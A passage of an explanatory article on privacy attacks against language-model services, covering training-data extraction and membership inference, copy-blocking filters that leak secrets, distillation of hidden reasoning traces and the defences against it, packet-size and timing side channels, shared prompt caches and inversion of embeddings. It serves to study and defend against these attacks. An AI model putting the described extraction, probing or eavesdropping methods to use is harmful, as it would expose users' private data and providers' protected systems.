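Even under a very strict privacy setting (ε = 0.1, δ = 0), p₁ can still be 42 percent when p₀ is 0.4. But if the passage is a random ten-digit patient number, p₀ is one in ten billion, and p₁ is at most 2.7 in ten billion even with ε = 1. The argument therefore matters most for predictable but protected text, such as a famous novel, and much less for a random secret that appears in only one record.

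Repetition weakens this protection because the standard guarantee covers one record at a time. If the patient number appears in 20 letters and each letter counts as a separate record, the effective ε is 20 instead of 1, and the bound rises to almost 5 percent.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two risks on GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Enron emails. Membership tests based on the model's raw loss tended to pick out the passages that were easiest to extract. Other tests corrected for how predictable each passage was, using another model's predictions or how well the passage compressed. These tracked extraction less closely, although one of them was the best at identifying training data. An operator who checks only for membership leaks could therefore miss boilerplate and other repetitive text that the model reproduces easily.

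Low extraction risk doesn't rule out membership inference either, since an attacker may be able to tell from a model's outputs that a record was in its training data even if the model can't recite it. A short exact match also doesn't prove that the model trained on that text. Liu and colleagues found passages outside the training data that were easy to extract, which is one reason Ahmed and colleagues required matches of at least 100 words.

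### Tests of training, decoding and API limits

Liu and colleagues used open models in place of commercial APIs to estimate how well several defences worked. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and BookSum, a collection of books and other long narratives with summaries. They calculated that an attacker with ideal settings could extract 20 percent of passages from the original model within about 4.3 billion queries (b = 32). The share fell to 0.4 percent for a version further trained with Tulu 3, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and ParaPO, which teaches it to prefer answers that don't copy its training text.

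When they combined this version with API limits, the share of extractable samples fell to 0.03 percent. The limit they varied is the length of the list of top tokens whose probabilities the API returns. Their method assumes that the attacker can choose the best decoding settings for tokens on that list, and it uses the model's ordinary probability for all others. The low figure therefore partly reflects an assumption about what the attacker can do with a shorter list. A caller who can still set the temperature and top-K without seeing any probabilities might do better than the estimate suggests.

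The researchers calculated all three percentages from token ranks and probabilities instead of sending billions of queries. An attacker with an ordinary budget couldn't extract many of the passages that count as extractable at b = 32.

In a separate test on web text, decoding settings clearly affected how much an attacker could extract. When the model sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the share of passages that could be extracted levelled off at around 1.5 percent, even with 100,000 tries per passage. The other passages each contained at least one token outside the top 40, so the model could never produce them in full. A provider can therefore prevent the extraction of some passages by fixing a low limit, but a lower limit also makes the remaining passages more likely to appear. The best limit for an attacker varies by passage, so letting callers choose the limit helps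 attackers.

Some providers have removed these controls. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5 as offering callers no decoding settings, while Anthropic's Claude models still offered some. Removing the settings takes away developers' ability to make answers more varied or more consistent, and it doesn't stop every attack. Ahmed and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all four commercial models, so fixing it at zero would not have prevented their results. Other controls did help them, since the amount they recovered from Gemini varied widely with two settings that discourage repetition.

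Differentially private training also reduced extraction when Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 and the Enron emails. But making ε much smaller brought little further improvement, particularly for passages of only ten tokens.

### Inferring membership from generated text

A model's text output may show whether the model trained on a document, even if it never recites the whole document. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) describes an attack that needs only text. The attacker gives the model the first half of a document, asks it to write the rest 50 or 100 times, and compares each attempt with the real second half. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and coverage is the share of the real second half that lies inside runs the model reproduced, ignoring runs below a minimum length. If the second half has 40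 words and an attempt reproduces one run of 12 and another of 8, its coverage is 50 percent. The attack can use the highest score from any attempt, since a close match is unlikely to be chance.

Hallinan and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

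| Model | Documents compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Famous books and books published after 2023 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Old and new Wikipedia articles | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries | 0.64 |
| Tülu 65B | Fine-tuning examples and similar examples left out | 0.86 |

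The high scores on books and Wikipedia articles are partly misleading because the documents outside the training data are all newer in those tests. A model may continue them badly only because its training data doesn't cover recent events. Comparing two versions of the same summary removes most of this difference, and GPT-4o's score then drops almost to chance. Hallinan and colleagues see the results as a sign that newer models are more resistant to membership inference.

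The result for Tülu, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public, is more worrying for operators. The attack came close to the AUROC of 0.92 that the best methods reached with full access to the model's probabilities. However, the attacker must already have the document, including enough text to prompt the model. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could be nearly certain about one person.

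### Filters that block copied text

A provider can check each reply against the training data and block copied text. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a version called memorization-free decoding. Before the system adds a token to the reply, it checks whether the token would complete a run of, say, 20 tokens that appears in the training data. If so, the system uses the most likely token that wouldn't. To search a huge dataset quickly, it uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one.

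GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has a filter that blocks suggestions when they share about 150 characters with a training example. Ippolito and colleagues tested it in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). When they asked for code in a slightly different style, Copilot produced memorized programs with the variable names changed or the whole program written as a comment. The exact text no longer matched, so the filter didn't block it. Some near-copies got through even without a style request, when the researchers prompted Copilot with text that appeared many times in a public training dataset. A copy of a patient's letter with a few words changed would reveal as much as the original.

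The filter can itself reveal training data. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on patient letters and blocks outputs that copy them exactly. An attacker who knows all of one patient's letter except the diagnosis asks the assistant to repeat three versions, one each with diabetes, asthma and gout. If the assistant repeats the first two but not the third, the attacker can conclude that the gout version is in the training data, even if the model never memorized it.

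Debenedetti and colleagues used this effect to find out when GitHub had collected Copilot's training data. Copilot lets users turn the filter off, so the researchers could compare suggestions with and without it. They tested code added to a popular project at different times. The filter never blocked code written after October 2021, which indicated that the training data ended then.

In a second experiment, they simulated a permanent filter on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. They added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list but did not train the models on them, so the models alone could not have leaked the keys. They reconstructed about 90 percent of the keys by testing which next tokens the filter blocked, using around 340,000 queries on average.

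Differentially private training doesn't prevent this, because it limits a record's influence on the model but not on the filter. Adding or removing one letter can change whether the filter blocks a sentence, however much noise the hospital added in training.

A filter that also blocks near-matches would stop more altered copies. Each block would reveal less, because a similar text could have triggered it instead of the exact one. But Copilot's filter already appeared to use approximate matching, and Debenedetti and colleagues still found the cutoff date, although they misjudged some older code. Looser matching also blocks more harmless text, such as the standard phrases that appear in thousands of medical letters.

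Providers could also say less about why they blocked a reply. When Ahmed and colleagues triggered Gemini's filter, the API returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material, so they knew exactly what had happened. A vaguer error would leave other explanations open. However, the attack on GPT-Neo needed no error message. The filter silently substituted another token, and the researchers could tell because the model failed to produce text that it would otherwise have repeated easily. To hide this, the provider would have to make the system fail on harmless text too, at random and often enough to confuse an attacker, which would annoy other users.

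A safer option is to choose carefully what goes on the filter's list. Confirming that a famous novel was in the training data may matter in a copyright case, but it does not expose anyone's medical history. For private records, Subramani and colleagues recommend removing or anonymizing personal information before training, which prevents both the model and the filter from revealing it.

Removing duplicates from the training data also reduces memorization, but the removal itself can leak information. Debenedetti and colleagues planted near-copies of a target image in a dataset, so that the clean-up step deleted most of them only if the target was there too. They could then tell whether the target was present by checking whether the copies had survived. Under this attack, a system with a nominal ε of 1 had an actual ε of at least 7.5. They still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated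 text is much easier to extract.

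## Does hiding a model's reasoning keep others from copying it?

Generated text can pass on a model's abilities as well as its training data, as the written solutions in Nie and colleagues' experiment did. Many of the strongest models now write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and competitors would like to train on these traces too. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return full traces in readable form.

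### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose the hospital's assistant has to calculate a drug dose for a patient who weighs 60 kilograms and has weak kidneys. The rule, invented for this example, is 15 milligrams per kilogram, halved for patients with weak kidneys. In its trace, the assistant multiplies 15 by 60 to get 900, notes the weak kidneys, and halves the dose. Its answer is just "450 milligrams".

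A student model that trains on the answer alone is given the patient's details and a number. It might learn that everyone gets 7.5 milligrams per kilogram, which also comes to 450. For an 80-kilogram patient with healthy kidneys, it would then answer 600 instead of 1,200. Enough examples would correct the mistake, but the trace prevents it by including both steps.

A trace also gives the student more to learn from each question. In distillation from text, the developer usually fine-tunes the student to assign a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. A five-token answer therefore provides five training targets, and a 2,000-token trace provides 2,000. The trace can also show where the teacher checks its work or abandons a failing approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation from reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

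To see how much a provider gains by withholding full traces, a researcher can train one student model on full traces and another on summaries. Their final scores mean little without their scores before training. Suppose the first student then solves 80 percent of a set of problems and the second 72 percent. If both started at 70 percent, the summaries gave only a fifth of the improvement that the full traces did. If both started at 50 percent, the summaries gave almost three-quarters of it, so withholding the full traces achieved much less.

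### What the caller receives

Providers can disclose reasoning at several levels, and some combine a summary with an encrypted block. In the dosage example, the caller would receive:

| Level of disclosure | What comes with the answer "450 milligrams" |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Every step, including the 900 milligrams and the reason for halving it |
| Summary | A note that the model calculated a dose from the patient's weight and adjusted it for kidney function |
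| Encrypted block | Data that only the provider can read |
| Nothing | No account of the reasoning |

Models with downloadable weights generally show the full reasoning trace. Google's Gemini did too at first, but Google soon began hiding it, probably for fear of distillation, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Summaries still give users some idea of how the model reached its answer, but developers lose detail they could use to find mistakes.

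An encrypted block lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning without showing it to anyone. Many APIs keep no memory of a conversation between requests, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation back each time. If the hospital's assistant pauses to look up a laboratory result, the program has to send back the encrypted reasoning, which it cannot read, along with the result, or the model must start again.

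Anthropic bills callers for Claude's reasoning tokens as output, whether or not the API returns the reasoning text.

Providers also have privacy reasons to hide reasoning traces. A trace may contain user data, database search results or secrets from the prompt, even when the answer includes none of them. For example, a model calculating a patient's dose might copy half of the patient's record into its trace, then reply with a single number. Researchers have recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models, and some of it contained private data.

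### The reported campaigns

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its protections to take hidden reasoning traces. DeepSeek's researchers later rebutted the allegations that they had relied on American models' outputs, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI has since told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the legal and policy site Just Security.

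Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
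| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

These figures amount to about 700 exchanges per account, so only a strict limit on each account would have made much difference. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. It says one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Khilar's simulated campaigns, described earlier, became harder to detect when they also mixed in unrelated requests.

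Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for US restrictions on chip exports.

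On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the six companies had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, in campaigns going back to at least late 2024. They added that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

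None of these counts measures how much the companies' models improved as a result. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Testing that claim would require knowing how the laboratories trained their models and how well the models would have done without the copied data, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that the training methods used in real campaigns are unknown.

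### How providers guard the reasoning

Anthropic's defences begin before a caller sends any requests. In February it said it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

Each request then goes through automated checks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) describes a two-stage classifier that checks for attempts to retrieve protected reasoning. Such systems typically run a test that uses little compute on all inputs and a more careful one on any that look suspicious. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes protections for responses as well as requests. Checking the response can catch hidden reasoning in the reply to a request that looked innocent.

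Further checks apply when a program sends an encrypted block back. According to Anthropic's support pages, on several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, the block works only for the account that created it or a linked one. For a company that uses the API directly, the account is the whole organisation, so colleagues can continue each other's conversations. The API can also check that nobody has altered the earlier conversation the block belongs to. These checks stop someone from moving a block to a different setting where its contents might be easier to extract.

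If a block fails the check because it came from a different account that is no longer in good standing, the API can drop it and let the model answer without that reasoning, according to *Preserved thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation. A developer whose program accidentally includes such a block still gets a reply, but it may be worse.

Anthropic first applied the protection against altered conversations to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and now applies it to every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

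The last step is enforcement. Users who repeatedly try to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits and can lose access. Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start. Speed matters because attackers replace closed accounts quickly. An attacker can collect far less from an account in two hours than in a month, but one with thousands of accounts in reserve can still make progress.

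These measures cause some problems for honest customers. According to Radar Digital, the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. At 0.1 percent, a business that sends a million legitimate requests would have 1,000 blocked by mistake. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no reply. Some developers also had to update their software to work with the new restrictions on encrypted blocks.

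### What the reported reduction measures

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report carried by the Deccan Chronicle refers specifically to reasoning tokens, quoting the number taken as "10 to 100 times lower".

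This is Anthropic's own estimate, and it covers only the distillers Anthropic has identified. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic also acknowledges it hasn't yet faced a sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the full set of protections and doesn't know how long the reduction will last.

In its November post, OpenAI discusses resistance to reasoning extraction separately from campaign detection. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other, since a model could refuse every attempt to extract its hidden reasoning while a campaign kept collecting its answers.

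Anthropic's estimate measures access to the reasoning, not how good a model a competitor could train on what is still available, which includes the answers and often summaries of the reasoning. The effect of losing 99 percent of the traces also depends on how many the competitor needed. For a narrow skill, a few thousand good examples may be enough.

### What happens after further training

After distillation, a competitor can keep training the student with reinforcement learning (RL). The student tries each problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of response that led to correct answers more likely. This requires problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks with tests, but no further output from the teacher.

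Javaheri and colleagues found that all the earlier tests of distillation defences they knew of had left this step out. Researchers, including those at Anthropic, had measured the student immediately after distillation and, if it did badly, concluded that the defence had worked.

Javaheri and colleagues trained a range of small open models on mathematics problems to see whether a competitor would stop there. RL alone beat distillation alone for all but one of the models, and distillation followed by RL beat both. A company trying to build the best possible model would therefore probably use both, as several published training methods already do.

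Combining distillation with RL works well because RL can only reinforce a correct answer if the student sometimes produces one. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries. If it gets 64 tries during training, it has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so it will usually learn nothing from the problem. If distillation raises its success rate to 5 percent, that chance rises to 96 percent. The student is still wrong 19 times out of 20 and would look like a poor copy in a test, but RL now has correct answers to reinforce.

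Distillation and RL also change a model in different ways. Distillation heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher did, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it can't yet carry out reliably. RL then concentrates the probability on the approaches that lead to correct answers. In the experiments, distillation did more to increase the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, while RL did more to improve its accuracy on the first attempt.

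Javaheri and colleagues then tested a defence called antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's choice of tokens so that its text becomes worse training data. They used three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. Students trained on the altered text did worse at first, but after RL the damage from the two weaker settings had almost disappeared. These students also did better than one trained with RL alone, so the altered text had still helped them.

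The damage from the strongest setting lasted, but mainly because that setting made the teacher model's answers so poor, and paying customers would receive the same answers. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

The next experiments tested summaries, which all three major providers use. The first used an open teacher model so that the summaries could be compared with the full traces. The summaries gave the key result of each step but left out the full derivations. One student learned from the full traces, and another from approximate reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers. The second student was worse after distillation, but after RL the two performed essentially the same on two sets of harder problems. Both were clearly better than a student that had skipped distillation.

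The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which the researchers also had full traces to compare. Claude's summaries were the shortest they examined but still contained enough to be useful. Students also benefited from a Gemini model's summaries, but the researchers couldn't tell how much these left out without the full traces.

The reconstructed reasoning only had to show the student a workable route to the answer, even if it differed from the teacher's real reasoning. A few hints can likewise help someone solve a problem they couldn't have started alone. This is a serious problem for summaries in general, because a summary that explains an answer well enough to satisfy a user will usually contain such hints.

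This finding calls for caution for several reasons. The students in the RL comparisons had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a rival laboratory would train. All the problems were in mathematics, where software can easily check an answer. On a third, easier set of problems, reconstructed reasoning sometimes made the student forget more than full traces did, and the researchers left that set out of their main comparison. They also avoided the providers' most capable models, partly for safety reasons.

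Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries to be just as useful to someone copying a model's skill at long software tasks, but they didn't test this. RL might make up for the missing detail as it did in mathematics, since tests can check programs too. But it might fall short if long software tasks depend on details that a summary omits.

### What visible answers still pass on

For some tasks, the answer contains most of the useful reasoning. A mathematical proof has to show its steps, and a working program contains the method its author chose. A provider could leave steps out of a proof, but a mathematician who asked for it needs them as much as a competitor does. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that no general limit on single responses is likely to prevent copying, because the same response can serve both the mathematician and the competitor.

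Agents reveal more than chatbots do. To fix a fault in a program, an agent may open several files, run a test, read the error and try again. Its user can often see these actions even when the reasoning between them is hidden. Someone who collects enough of these records can train a student model to take similar actions in similar situations.

A competitor can also learn from a model without copying its answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a set of criteria, then used the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning. If a stronger model scores ten answers from a student model, the student can learn which to prefer from the scores alone. Hiding Claude's reasoning would make little difference, because the competitor wants the grade. Anthropic also says that some companies use its models to write large numbers of new problems for their own models to practise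 on.

Refusing to answer protects a model more than hiding its reasoning does, but it is practical only where a provider is willing to lose legitimate users. Anthropic blocks many cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this defeated a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Blocking requests would make little sense for ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

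Javaheri and colleagues place more hope in defences that examine many requests together, because a campaign may be recognisable even when each request looks normal. But they say existing versions mostly detect campaigns after the fact. Anthropic's more recent claim to have closed accounts within two hours suggests detection is improving. Collecting and comparing customers' requests still carries the privacy risks described earlier.

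Hiding the full reasoning trace makes copying slower and more expensive. A competitor has to process the summaries and answers before using them, and may need more reinforcement learning (RL) to make up for what is missing. RL uses more computing power than any other part of a language model's later training, so a small group may not be able to afford it. Hiding the trace hinders a large laboratory much less if it planned to use RL anyway. The laboratory can still learn from the proofs, programs and grades the model gives every customer.

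## What do timing, length and embeddings give away?

Someone who can't read a response may still learn something about it from its size and timing. Other customers of the same provider may learn something from how quickly it answers their own requests. Many operators store their documents as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and an attacker who obtains these can often rebuild the text.

### Eavesdropping on encrypted replies

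Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides each packet's contents but barely hides its size, because the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a constant. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can subtract the constant to get the length of each token. If the hospital's assistant streams "You may have gout" one word at a time, that person can work out lengths of 3, 4, 5 and 5 characters, counting the spaces.

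Many sentences fit the same lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns in English, so a sentence missing one of each has almost 800,000 possible completions. To choose among them, they trained a language model to turn lengths into text, using the preceding sentence as context and sample replies to learn the target assistant's usual phrasing. The model accurately reconstructed 29 percent of responses and identified the topic of 55 percent. The internet company Cloudflare then began adding a random amount of filler to each token.

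Sending several tokens per packet also hides their individual lengths, but the overall pattern can still identify a topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 commercial models 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering question from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 wordings left out of training.

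Each classifier's score is its average precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the attacker flags. The classifiers scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models, between 82 and 84 percent on Google's Gemini models, and between 71 and 78 percent on Amazon's Nova models.

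A real eavesdropper would see far more innocent conversations than suspicious ones. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an attacker could catch 20 percent of the target conversations on those 17 models with no false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and it is sensitive to very small error rates. If a classifier wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 innocent conversations while still catching 20 percent of the target ones, only 17 percent of the conversations it flagged would be about money laundering. A test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions is too small to rule out an error rate that low.

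The length of the whole reply can also leak information. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that estimated the number of tokens from the total response time, then used that count to infer the language of a translation or the category a model had chosen.

### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Attack score before (%) | Attack score after (%) |
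|---|---|---|
| Random filler added to each token | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Five tokens sent at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Fake packets sent at random times | 98.1 | 93.3 |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test, though it makes text appear in bursts. Adding fake packets keeps the text flowing smoothly but doubles or triples the traffic. Adding filler hides sizes but not timing.

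A drop of four or five points may matter more than it seems. In the main test, one model with a score of 93.4 percent had a projected precision of 100 percent when the attacker settled for catching 5 percent of the target conversations, but only 2.3 percent when the attacker tried to catch 10 percent.

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't reply. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), explains that OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed response, and that Mistral does something similar. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own service. Users can also turn off streaming, where the service allows it, or use a VPN.

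A provider's padding may not protect the operator's users. If the hospital's server receives padded text from the provider, removes the padding and streams the words to a doctor's browser one by one, an eavesdropper near the doctor sees the original lengths. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, found this weakness in common software for building chatbots. They correctly identified a conversation's topic, from ten medical topics, 73 percent of the time when they watched GPT-4o's API, which grouped tokens, and 92 percent of the time when they watched a chatbot built on top of it. They also reconstructed whole conversations, recovering about 70 percent of the information on average. The attacker had already collected thousands of examples from the same application, and the prompts followed a fixed structure, so free-ranging conversations may be harder to recover.

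Hiding only packet sizes leaves other clues. Many services speed up a model with speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, includes the abstract of a study that used these bursts to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Against one speculative decoding method, the attack was right 78 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 24 percent at 1.0, compared with 2 percent for random guessing.

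Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. They could tell which of six kinds of task a new prompt involved, such as coding or summarising, 67 percent of the time from the reply packets alone, compared with 17 percent for guessing. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, and identified the task in 54 to 59 percent of cases from the rhythm of the agents' requests, without using sizes or volumes. These results suggest that a defence has to disguise sizes, timing and bursts together. The researchers ran the models themselves, so the figures don't measure the protections on commercial services.

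### What a shared cache discloses

A language model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. The intermediate results for each token depend only on the text before it, so when two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can save the results for that opening and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) found in a test on a small open model that the first token arrived in 22 percent of the usual time when the prompt was cached.

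If all customers share a cache, one customer can find out what another has sent. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a long medical report and wants to know whether a clinic has submitted it to an AI service. The attacker sends the same report to that service, and an unusually fast answer suggests that somebody else sent it recently.

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used a second account to send prompts whose first 95 percent was identical, and checked whether these got faster answers than entirely new prompts did. They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so only for an embedding model, and kept its chat model's cache within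 each organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

The attack works poorly on short prompts, and Gu and colleagues couldn't use it to recover an unknown prompt token by token. They couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and each guess they sent entered the cache, which spoiled repeated measurements. They think a standard form with a few private details filled in might be an easier target.

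Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers. Gu and colleagues expect this to reduce speed only slightly, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek isolate their caches, but places more emphasis on the lost memory and speed. The size of the loss depends on how much text the users have in common. If 500 doctors at a hospital use the same long system prompt, the provider has to process it 500 times if each doctor has a separate cache, but only once if the whole hospital shares one.

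Addagada proposes sharing the opening that customers' prompts have in common and adding a secret key for each customer from the point where the prompts diverge. In a simulation, this kept an estimated 93 percent of the benefit of caching. The method relies on the shared opening containing nothing that identifies a customer.

The provider can also delay cached answers so that they take as long as uncached ones. The cache then still saves computing power but no longer gives customers faster answers. Delaying only the first token isn't enough, because the model keeps generating during the delay and the held tokens then arrive together. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that delays the whole stream, but only when a series of requests looks like probing. The system also holds related replies until all are ready, so that their order doesn't show which one was cached.

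Giving each account its own cache doesn't protect people who share an account. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts when customers connected directly. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, used its own account for all its customers, so they shared a cache. Every test prompt from a second OpenRouter customer hit the cache on Groq, as did 4.8 percent on OpenAI. Fahey didn't need to time the answers from these two providers, because their APIs report how many tokens came from the cache. The sharing stopped when OpenRouter customers supplied their own provider keys. Any operator that serves many clients through one account could create the same problem.

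### Rebuilding text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand long, that represents the meaning of a text. An embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar lists, so "kidney failure" is close to "renal disease" even though they share no words. A typical retrieval system stores an embedding of every document, computes one for the user's question, and fetches the documents whose embeddings are closest to it.

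Attackers can turn some embeddings back into text, which operators have often assumed is impossible. In 2023, Morris and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack called Vec2Text. It guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one, and uses the difference to improve the guess. Within 50 rounds, it recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly.

Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated that test in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and got 94 percent. The attack recovered only 8 percent of longer passages exactly (about 81 tokens, using an OpenAI embedding model), although it got most of the individual words right. It also recovered 36 percent of easy passwords and 4 percent of hard ones.

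The attack still works on commercial embedding models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used it on texts of 60 to 80 characters with at most five rounds of correction:

| Embedding model | Health questions recovered exactly (%) | General instructions recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
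| GTR-base (open) | 14.8 | 11.1 |

The health questions were chatbot prompts. Many of them probably began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. The results don't show how well the attack would work on a doctor's notes.

### Protecting embeddings without spoiling search

Search needs only the rough position of each embedding, while exact reconstruction depends on fine detail, so blurring the numbers can hurt an attacker more than a user. Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. They measured search quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between the reconstructed and original text on a scale from 0 to 100:

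| Dataset | Search quality, before → after | Text overlap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 → 0.281 | 59.1 → 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 → 0.206 | 38.5 → 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 → 0.245 | 63.1 → 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 → 0.844 | 35.9 → 27.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 → 0.256 | 56.6 → 24.2 |

Search hardly suffered, but the attack model had trained on full-precision embeddings. An attacker who trained one on 8-bit embeddings might recover more.

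Adding random noise to embeddings protects them less well against an attack designed to remove it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each number severely weakened Vec2Text and barely affected search. Vec2Text failed partly because it compared a noisy stolen embedding with a noisy embedding of its own guess, so the two errors added up. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a model to remove the noise first. Their text overlap score was about 154 percent higher than Vec2Text's on the same kind of noisy embeddings. The attacker needed only one noisy copy of each stolen embedding, so reusing the same noise to stop attackers from averaging it out would not have helped. Adding much more noise would harm search, which tolerates only very small changes according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026).

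Another option is to transform the embeddings. In *Transform Before You Query* (2025), this cut the overlap achieved by Vec2Text from 52.5 to below 3, while search found about 1 percent fewer of the relevant documents. Some transformations depend on a secret. A secret rotation, for example, preserves all the distances between embeddings, so it doesn't affect search. But *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an intruder who finds the rotation in the server's settings can reverse it, after which Vec2Text works as well as before.

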